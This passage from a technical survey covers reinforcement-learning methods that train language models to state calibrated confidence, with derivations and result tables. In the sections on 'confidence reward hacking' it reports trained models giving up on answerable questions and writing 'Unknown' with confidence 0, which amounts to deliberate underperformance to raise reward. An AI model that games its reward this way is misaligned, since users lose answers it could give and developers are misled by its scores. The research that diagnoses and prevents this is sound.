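COREA compares each rollout's stated confidence with the same group target, so if all eight rollouts state 0.9, it subtracts the same distance from each reward. GRPO then subtracts the mean reward, which cancels the confidence part. Under RLCR, the penalties would still differ, at 0.01 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones. That difference can teach the model to write 0.9 less often after answers that look wrong, but it gives no direct evidence that 0.6 would be better.

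The signal is also weak when the stated confidences differ only a little. Finlay and colleagues found this with CALIBER, which trains a model to state one confidence before its reasoning and another after its answer. Suppose the early confidences in a group are all 0.8 or 0.9 and the success rate is 0.625. The squared-error rewards for 0.8 and 0.9 differ by 0.045. A right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one for correctness, and another 0.8 for the final confidence if the model states 0.9 in both cases. The outcome therefore changes the total reward by 1.8, forty times as much as the choice between 0.8 and 0.9 does. When Finlay and colleagues trained all the rewards together from the start, the early confidences collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

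To fix this, Finlay and colleagues add a warm-up stage that rewards the model only for the early confidence and for correct formatting. When all the rollouts in a group are well formatted, their advantages depend only on how close each early confidence is to the success rate. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7B model and 100 for the 30B model. They chose these lengths because the early confidences consistently covered a wide range by then.

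The 7B warm-up may have needed so many steps partly because its version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a 0.045 difference in reward stays a 0.045 difference in advantage, even when it is the only difference in the group. Dividing would enlarge it, but would also enlarge differences that come only from noise in the estimated success rate.

A model can state a wide range of confidence values without matching them to how hard the questions are. After training, the 30B model's early confidence still averaged about 0.9 on every test set, regardless of difficulty. A longer warm-up might have helped, or the later rewards may have undone what the model learned in the first stage.

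CoCA, from *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also trains the model to state its confidence before answering, with the group's success rate as the target, but it computes separate advantages for correctness and calibration and applies each only to the tokens responsible for it. This prevents the correctness reward from overwhelming the calibration signal on the confidence tokens. Finlay and colleagues left this separation out of CoCA-lite to keep their comparison simple, which may help explain why its 30B model learned to state almost the same number every time.

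### Comparing COREA's reward forms

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the three group distances with versions that use the rollout's own mark as the target. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 mathematics problems for 80 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The results are averages over six test sets, four in mathematics, one in science and one in common-sense reasoning:

| Distance | ECE, group target | ECE, instance target | AUROC, group target | AUROC, instance target |
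|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Squared | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| KL or logarithmic | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Plain RLVR had an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.50, so the squared group reward improved ranking but did not reduce calibration error. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect unstable training, since they stopped every run at the same step. Another possible explanation is that the group signal is weak. In the example with eight rollouts, changing the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the reward by 0.25 under the absolute distance but only 0.075 under the squared distance. The squared group reward can work with enough training, however. Finlay and colleagues also used squared error to train COREA-lite for 500 steps with 32 rollouts per prompt, and it reached an ECE of 0.079 on familiar mathematics problems.

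They recommend the absolute group reward as a balance between accuracy and calibration. The logarithmic instance reward had slightly better calibration and ranking, and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower, which is within the reported uncertainty. That uncertainty reflects repeated tests of the trained models, not differences between training runs. The comparison gives no clear reason to prefer group targets in general.

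More rollouts did not reliably improve calibration either. With the absolute group reward, ECE was 0.10 with four rollouts, 0.12 with eight, 0.10 with 16 and 0.17 with 32. CaOPD, by contrast, remained overconfident with four. Noisy targets do less harm in training by reward than in imitation, because reward moves the model toward the number with the highest average reward and does not require it to reproduce the spread of the targets. Noise therefore slows learning more than it changes the result. This doesn't explain why 32 rollouts gave the worst calibration, which may be due to chance in a single training run.

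### Numbers the model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can only favor one stated confidence over another if both appear in the rollouts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, from September 2026, uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence numbers a model states before reinforcement learning. Its authors sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

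To see how this slows training, treat the choice of confidence as a choice among values $c_1,\dots,c_n$ with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and logits $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$, and $J=\sum_j\pi_ju_j$ the model's average reward. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

The size of the update for a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, and it writes 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.6 with probability 0.02. Under squared error, the derivative for "0.6" is 0.0024. If the model wrote both numbers equally often, the derivative would be 0.031, about thirteen times as large. If one number has probability $1-\delta$, the absolute derivatives for all the numbers add up to at most $2\delta$.

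A second result gives a lower bound on the Brier score of a model that stays with its favoured numbers. If every number it uses is at least a distance $D$ from the true probability $p$, its expected Brier score is at least $p(1-p)+D^2$. For example, a model that only writes 0.9, 0.95 or 1.0 on a prompt with a true probability of 0.4 has an expected Brier score at least 0.25 above the minimum. Sampling eight rollouts does not help much. If numbers near the right one have a total probability of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one such number.

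These results show that learning starts slowly, but they do not rule out eventual success. A real model also shares its parameters across prompts, so a high reward for stating low confidence on one prompt can make low confidence more likely on others. COREA's small model started with nearly all its confidence numbers close to 1.0 and still learned a much wider range. Its training loss included a small bonus for varied output, which may have helped.

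Still, the problem was visible in the same paper's training runs of Qwen3-8B with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO. In the runs without a remedy, eight rollouts contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. Calibration error fell during training, but so did AUROC, from 71–74% to 64–68%. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, than on the easier MATH-500, but mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

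The finished models nevertheless had a higher AUROC on separate mathematics tests than before training. For RLCR, it rose from 71.9% to 82.4%. The difference may arise because the training program dropped every group in which the answers were all right or all wrong. The remaining prompts, which had mixed results, differ less clearly in difficulty, so a confidence score has less to pick up. Dropping the uniform groups also removes group targets of exactly 0 and 1, so a method such as CoCA never trains on prompts where every rollout fails.

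### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model with CalibSFT and its hybrid targets before reinforcement learning. The balanced training set keeps 34,900 of about 1.8 million sampled responses, with 349 for each of 100 confidence values.

Many of these examples are wrong answers with low confidence. The model should learn the low number but not the faulty reasoning, so CalibSFT trains on the confidence in every response but on the reasoning and answer only in correct ones. It averages the loss over the confidence tokens separately from the reasoning and answer tokens, then weights the two averages equally. Otherwise, the few confidence tokens would have almost no effect on the loss compared with thousands of reasoning tokens.

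The table compares five reinforcement-learning methods with and without CalibSFT, using Qwen3-8B. C3RL, the only one not described so far, states confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9 and rewards it using reference accuracies. The values are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning, on a scale of 100:

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
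|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.46 → 8.59 | 82.36 → 86.32 | 31.17 → 18.20 | 69.38 → 71.31 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 16.94 → 14.28 | 81.05 → 86.99 | 23.98 → 18.89 | 69.88 → 73.93 |
| CoCA | 19.95 → 18.51 | 80.66 → 85.63 | 24.12 → 18.89 | 66.79 → 71.22 |
| DCPO | 12.16 → 10.39 | 78.21 → 85.08 | 32.41 → 17.31 | 68.13 → 72.75 |
| C3RL | 28.06 → 14.35 | 68.36 → 79.70 | 48.00 → 17.38 | 62.19 → 63.03 |

Every average improved. CalibSFT also more than tripled the entropy of the confidence tokens during reinforcement learning, which fits the explanation that the model had been trying too few numbers. But the models with CalibSFT also had 180 extra steps of training on good confidence targets, so the table alone can't show how much of the gain comes from better exploration. (The CoCA row is not a test of early confidence, because the prompt places the number after the answer.)

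The balanced training set worsens calibration on easy questions, where low confidence is usually mistaken. After CalibSFT alone, the model answered 94.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, but its ECE rose from 3.35 to 30.61. Since it was almost always right, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence. RLCR then lowered ECE to 2.81, but Rewarding Doubt and CoCA left it at about 18. Across all methods and datasets, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 comparisons, with the largest reductions on tests where the original method was badly overconfident.

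### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in that answer all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence $s$ that its reasoning is correct. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(q-s)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,s^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

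The penalty pulls the two numbers together after a right answer and pushes confidence in the reasoning towards 0 after a wrong one. The verifier marks only the answer, so no part of the reward checks the reasoning.

The extra penalty makes the reward improper. If an answer has a probability $\rho$ of being right and both weights equal $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest at

$$q=\frac{\rho}{1+\lambda\rho(1-\rho)},\qquad s=\rho q.$$

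With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the best answer confidence is 0.4 and the best reasoning confidence is 0.2. RL-ARC therefore teaches some underconfidence. This can lower calibration error on unfamiliar questions, where models trained with RLCR tend to be overconfident.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, while AUROC stayed at 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar tasks. A general lowering of confidence would not explain this improvement in ranking.

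### Confidence at each step of an agent's task

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. Someone supervising it may want to know after each action whether the attempt is likely to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) trained agents to state the probability of success at every step. Many routes may lead to the goal, so it can be hard to define whether an individual action is correct. The method therefore uses the outcome of the whole attempt, $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), as the target for each step.

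At a given step, the agent states a confidence $c$ and earns

$$r=w_{\text{cal}}\bigl[1-(c-Y)^2\bigr]+w_\varphi\,4c(1-c)+0.2\,e,$$

where $e$ is 1 if the confidence has the right format and 0 otherwise. Training on live tasks then gives every step of attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_{i,t}=(Y_i-\bar Y)+(r_{i,t}-\bar r),$$

where the bars are means over six attempts at the same task. A success raises the probability of all the actions that led to it, and the second term favours steps with a better confidence.

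The spread term, $4c(1-c)$, is 1 at $c=0.5$ and 0 at both ends of the scale. It keeps the agent from always writing 0 or 1, but it also changes the best number. With a calibration weight of 1, the expected reward is highest at

$$c=\frac{p+2w_\varphi}{1+4w_\varphi}.$$

Hathidara used $w_\varphi=0.1$, so an agent with a 5% chance of success should state about 0.18. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent trained there with this reward stated an average confidence of 0.161, which is close to 0.18.

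An alternative term rewards confidence numbers that are far from their group's average, whatever that average is, so it does not pull them towards 0.5. With this term, average confidence was 0.085 and ECE over all steps was 0.054, compared with 0.115 for the original spread term.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 0.475 in ALFWorld and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.419. Most of the improvement from training came from the model learning that it usually fails. Across all steps, the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, about what an agent would get by always stating the share of steps that end in success.

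The agents made a more useful gain at the first step, before any feedback, where AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. This gain came from recognising which tasks they would fail. They did not become detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. That is harder to learn from these rewards because all six attempts at a task share one target when they all succeed or all fail. In TextWorld, a set of text games, early confidence became better at separating attempts at the same task, but a control run without the calibration reward did not show whether that reward was the cause.

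### GRPO, RLOO and PPO

Hathidara also compared GRPO, RLOO and PPO, three ways of turning rewards into updates, using recorded attempts at tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, while PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. The calibration reward in this test was based on the order of the confidences, plus the spread term. Over two runs, AUROC was 0.613 and 0.676 with GRPO and 0.801 and 0.876 with RLOO. PPO scored 0.500 both times because the model never learned to write its confidence in a readable format, so the result doesn't measure how well PPO trains confidence.

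RLOO's baseline cannot by itself explain its lead. For a group of $G$ rollouts,

$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

so RLOO's advantages equal the mean-centred ones multiplied by a constant, 8/7 for the eight responses per group in this test. The gap must have another source, perhaps division by the standard deviation or some other difference in settings. GRPO also did much better in another WebShop experiment, with an AUROC of 0.845 for the ranking reward and 0.864 for squared error. The spread term may therefore have caused part of its trouble. The WebShop recordings contain only about 20 successful steps, too few to recommend RLOO in general.

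In that other experiment, the form of the reward mattered little for ranking. Six forms, including squared, logarithmic and absolute error, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 with overlapping confidence intervals, while the task reward alone gave 0.559. These results do not show that absolute error is safe with single outcomes, because AUROC does not measure whether stated confidences are too close to 0 or 1.

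### Judging numbers and supplying them

A reward only scores the numbers the model writes, while distillation supplies the right number. The difference is greatest when the model almost always writes the same number. In the earlier example, the target is 0.6, but the student gives "1.0" a probability of 0.999 and "0.6" only 0.0005. With eight rollouts per group, "0.6" will appear in only about one group in 250, and in the others the reward provides no direct evidence about that number.

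Distillation does not depend on this luck, because it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token. In the example, the derivative for "0.6" is about 0.00008 for the expected squared-error reward, 0.005 for reverse KL and 0.90 for forward KL. Reverse KL therefore shares some of the reward's weakness, although these values do not predict training speed because the methods scale their updates differently.

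Training by reward can work with only right-or-wrong marks. If answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, RLCR gives the highest average reward for stating 0.6, even though no single target is 0.6. A model trained to imitate the marks learns to write only 1.0 or 0.0. Training by reward also doesn't need a teacher that can copy a number from its context.

Confidence learned from supplied numbers may also transfer less well than confidence learned by reward. CalibSFT alone lowered Qwen3-8B's average AUROC on the general reasoning tests from 65.7% to 61.2%. RLCR alone raised it to 69.4%, and the two together raised it to 71.3%.

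## Keeping task accuracy while training calibration

A model can get a calibration error and a Brier score of zero by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. A reward for correct answers is meant to prevent this, which is why Finlay and colleagues keep one in CALIBER. Whether that reward is enough depends on the scoring rule and the weight of the calibration penalty.

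### What a higher success rate earns

Suppose a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and honestly states $p$ as its confidence. The average rewards below, one for each scheme, are derived algebraically for this idealised model, not measured in experiments.

If the reward is only the negative squared error, the average is $-p(1-p)$. This has its highest value, 0, both when the model always succeeds and when it always fails. RLCR adds a reward of 1 for a right answer, so the average becomes

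$$J_{\text{RLCR}}(p)=p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This expected reward always rises with $p$, so a model that reports its confidence honestly never gains by answering less accurately. But the reward barely rises when $p$ is near zero. Raising the success rate from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under plain RLVR, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The model therefore has little incentive to improve on hard prompts.

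With the logarithmic score at full weight, the average reward and its derivative are

$$J_{\log}(p)=p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p),\qquad J_{\log}'(p)=1+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The derivative is negative for any success rate below $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$. On such a prompt, the model earns less as it gets slightly better.

A group target avoids most of this problem. The success rate over $N$ rollouts has a variance of $p(1-p)/N$, so the average reward with squared error is $p-p(1-p)/N$. The table shows how fast each reward rises with the success rate:

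| Success rate | Correctness only | Squared error only | Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | Correctness and log score | Correctness and squared error, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.10 | −1.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 1.10 |

These slopes equal the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence, for the schemes that score each answer against its own mark. Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.0975 and a wrong one gets −0.0025, a difference of 0.1. Versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation enlarge this small difference again, but they also enlarge differences that come only from the stated confidences. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 gets −0.25, so one stray confidence can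 outweigh the reward for solving the problem.

### When giving up pays

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly, because in any rollout it can write "Unknown", state a confidence of 0 and receive a reward of 0. Under the full-weight logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a negative average reward unless its chance of success is above about 0.65. Giving up therefore has a higher average reward on many questions that the model would get right more than half the time.

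Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They write a reward scheme as two functions of the stated confidence $c$, with $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
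- **Proper scoring:** the average reward, $pf(c)+(1-p)g(c)$, is highest at $c=p$.
- **Best effort:** the reward of an honest model, $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, rises with $p$.

The third condition is needed because a model can always imitate a weaker one. If its true chance of success is 0.6, it can lower its success rate to 0.3 by answering properly half the time and writing gibberish otherwise. If an honest model received more reward with a success rate of 0.3 than with 0.6, this sabotage would increase the model's reward.

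Their main theorem turns the definition into a test that takes a few lines. A scheme is non-hackable, in a weak sense that allows ties, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{for all } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+).$$

The first part covers proper scoring and interpretability. The second requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence approaches 0. This is enough for best effort because the derivative of the honest reward is $f(p)-g(p)$. This difference starts at zero or above and stays there because $f$ rises and $g$ falls.

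RLCR only just passes this test. Its rewards for right and wrong answers are both 0 at zero confidence, so its honest reward is flat there. The full-weight logarithmic score fails because its reward for a right answer goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero. Squared error with a weight of 2 also fails, and giving up then earns more reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below one half.

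Damani and colleagues pointed out that their reward does not encourage correctness if the logarithmic score replaces squared error. Their guarantee extends to other proper scoring rules only if the score is bounded and meets a condition on its size.

Reducing the weight of the calibration term is a simple remedy. With a weight of one half, the honest reward under squared error is $(p+p^2)/2$, and its slope at a success rate of 5% is 0.55 instead of 0.10. Reducing the weight also nearly fixes the logarithmic score. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, the slope is negative only for success rates below 1 in 203, and restricting confidence to values above that level removes the remaining problem.

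CALIBER has two calibration penalties, so its honest reward is slightly worse than RLCR's on very hard prompts. With 32 rollouts, CALIBER's reward is $p^2-p(1-p)/32$ plus a constant, so always failing gets a slightly higher reward than trying if the success rate is below 1 in 33. The largest gain from failing is about 0.0002, which is too small to matter in practice.

### What happened when models could give up

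Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards and otherwise comparable settings. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two of each question's source passages at random. If a removed passage was relevant, the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions:

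| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 |
| Correctness and squared error, weight 2 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 |
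| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | 95.0 / 74.3 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 |
| Correctness and squared error, weight 1 (RLCR) | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 |

Without a correctness reward, accuracy fell to zero even on easy BigMath questions, which the model could otherwise answer correctly 95% of the time. Answering with a 95% success rate and stating 95% confidence gives an average squared error of 0.0475, while giving up and stating 0% confidence gives an error of zero.

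On HotpotQA-Modified, the two hackable rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions. With double-weight squared error, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions selectively. With the logarithmic score, the losses were 68%, 85% and 90%, although the largest loss in percentage points was on easy questions. Near the end of training, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

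A developer could overlook this kind of hacking because overall accuracy may still rise if the model gives up on only its hardest questions while improving on the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty shows the drop on the hardest questions.

The theory doesn't predict how severe hacking will be in a particular run. On DeepMath-103K, the same two rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing at every level. On ordinary HotpotQA, with all the passages present, they reduced it by about one percentage point or less. On hard BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time, well below both thresholds for giving up, yet double-weight squared error barely affected accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

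Abandoning a question may not always be a loss. When the relevant passage is missing, a user might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right, although the verifier marks "Unknown" as wrong. But the model trained with the full logarithmic score also abandoned many questions it could have answered.

### Small losses under a safe reward

A non-hackable reward guarantees only that an honest model should do its best. Models usually start out overconfident, and for them giving up can be an improvement even under RLCR. If the model states $q$ but succeeds with probability $p$, its average RLCR reward is

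$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2,$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is more than twice $p$. A model that states 0.95 on a prompt it solves 30% of the time averages −0.33. It would earn 0.09 by stating 0.3 and 0 by giving up, so giving up brings nearly four fifths of the gain from honest reporting. Which of the two the model learns may depend on which it happens to try first.

Tan and colleagues' other rewards give some idea of how much a flat reward costs. They designed two families of non-hackable schemes, named for the direction in which they let the model err. The overconfidence schemes penalise a number that is slightly too high less than one that is slightly too low, and the underconfidence schemes do the opposite. The number in each name sets the strength of the bias. The table gives the slope of the honest reward at a success rate of 5%, calculated from their formulas, and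 accuracy on DeepMath-103K:

| Reward | Slope at 5% | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.66 | 52.6% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.18 | 53.2% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.13 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.08 | 51.9% | 38.8% | 41.1% |
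| Underconfidence-4 | 0.07 | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.05 | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Accuracy tends to fall as the reward gets flatter, but most of the differences are small. RLCR loses about two points. The exception is the Brier–log hybrid, which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It is strictly non-hackable, but it lost between 13 and 20 points of accuracy on DeepMath-103K. Tan and colleagues still describe the accuracies of all these schemes as largely similar to those from training on correctness alone.

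The hybrid's slope is only slightly lower than Underconfidence-4's, so flatness alone can't explain such a large drop. The hybrid also has no limit on its penalty for confident mistakes. The penalty for a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence is 3.6, compared with 0.98 under RLCR, so an overconfident model can gain much more by giving up early in training. On BigMath and HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy with the hybrid stayed within three points of accuracy when training on correctness alone.

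Developers could use the overconfidence schemes to protect accuracy on hard prompts, but calibration would be somewhat worse. Across the datasets and models, schemes nearer the overconfident end generally produced more overconfident models. On BigMath, training with Overconfidence-1000 produced models only slightly less overconfident than training with the correctness reward alone, while RLCR and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models.

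### Separate credit for the answer and the number

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues proved that when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that reduces calibration error. Training such a model to answer correctly more often also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, stops the calibration reward from acting directly on the answer.

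The proof assumes fixed accuracy when deriving how to reduce calibration error, so it omits the way higher accuracy can improve calibration. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy by one point. It raises average confidence by one point multiplied by the difference between the mean confidence of right and wrong answers. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) cannot widen. In principle, a model can improve both accuracy and calibration by answering more questions correctly.

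The conflict does arise when training treats the target as a fixed number and applies one advantage to the whole response. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. Seven of the eight state 0.9, and one of the wrong ones states 0.2. The table compares the advantages under RLCR, which apply to every token, with those under DCPO:

| Rollouts | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence |
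|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, stating 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| 5 wrong, stating 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| 1 wrong, stating 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.58 | 1.74 |

The last rollout contains a wrong answer and a sensible stated confidence. RLCR makes the whole response more likely, including the faulty reasoning, whereas DCPO makes the stated confidence more likely and the reasoning less likely.

DCPO has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the confidence earns more the closer it is to the hybrid target. As in CoCA, DCPO calculates a separate advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens.

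This removes the direct incentive to give up, whichever scoring rule applies to the confidence, because the answer tokens are not rewarded for being easy to predict. As with CaOPD, the separation is incomplete because both parts update the same weights. The method also does not reward reasoning that helps the model judge its answer, such as checking a result in a second way, unless that reasoning makes the answer more accurate.

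DCPO needs little extra computation. Its responses averaged 1,292 tokens, compared with 1,300 for GRPO. A penalty of 1 for the wrong format reduced formatting errors from 1.6% of responses to about 0.2% within 40 steps.

### What the DCPO ablations show

Ma and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time. The values are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B:

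| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Without the instance target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Without the group target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Without on-policy calibration | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Removing separate credit doubled the calibration error and cost 3.5 points of accuracy, which supports their main argument.

The 2.1-point drop in accuracy from removing the group target is harder to explain, because with separate credit the confidence target should not directly affect the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the noisier instance target, and the size of their updates did fluctuate more without the group target. This noise could affect the reasoning through the shared parameters. When they set the group target's weight to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, accuracy was 58.7%, 59.4%, 60.8%, 61.1% and 60.5%. These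 results fit their explanation, but the differences are small, and about four fifths of the 2.1-point drop came from two sets of AMC competition problems.

The model in the last row seems to have been trained with GRPO for 120 steps and then for 80 more on calibration alone, using squared error. Its accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 60.4% for the GRPO model. Ma and colleagues had trained the GRPO model without asking for a confidence number, and its accuracy fell to 57.4% when they added that request to the test prompt. Most of the gap may therefore come from the change of format, not from the calibration reward. Tan and colleagues' runs with squared error alone collapsed completely, but this result shows that a short period of calibration-only training does not always have that effect.

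### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves calibration without loss of accuracy. Later comparisons disagree widely. Each row compares RLCR with the same model trained by reinforcement learning on correctness alone:

| Study | Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, hard BigMath | 32.3% | 31.2% | −1.1 |
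| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, hard HotpotQA-Modified | 21.0% | 20.3% | −0.7 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, GPQA | 38.6% | 38.7% | +0.1 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B, GPQA | 59.9% | 42.8% | −17.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
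| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, five mathematics sets | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5% | 65.8% | −8.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% | −3.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 59.7% | 53.4% | −6.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% | −7.8 |

The first two studies give the cleaner comparisons because they changed little else in the training set-up. On Finlay and colleagues' familiar mathematics problems, accuracy with every calibration method was within 1.6 points of plain RLVR, and some of the 7B versions were slightly more accurate. With 1,000 test problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

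RLCR probably lowered accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Part of its loss could again come from the request for a confidence number, which the GRPO model never had to answer in training. But DCPO was trained with the same request and was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, DCPO also matched GRPO on average, while RLCR fell behind.

Accuracy fell most on difficult tests, as expected from a reward that is nearly flat for low success rates. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.2% on MATH-500 but from 42.5% to 32.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. In programming, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval+, where the GRPO-trained model solved 94.4% of the problems, and by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5, where that model solved 32.0%.

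Still, a flat reward is probably not the only cause, because Tan and colleagues used the same reward and accuracy on hard questions fell by about two points at most. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, while the version Ma and colleagues describe does. Dividing may have amplified the noise from the stated confidences on prompts where most answers were wrong, though neither study tested this.

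### CaOPD and the "capability tax"

Zhang and colleagues report the largest accuracy losses overall and call them a "capability tax", which they say is inevitable when a reward includes calibration penalties. They also tested CAR, a reward method for tool-using agents, which was 5.5 to 12.9 points less accurate than GRPO. When CaOPD was applied to SDPO, its accuracy was close to or higher than that of SDPO alone.

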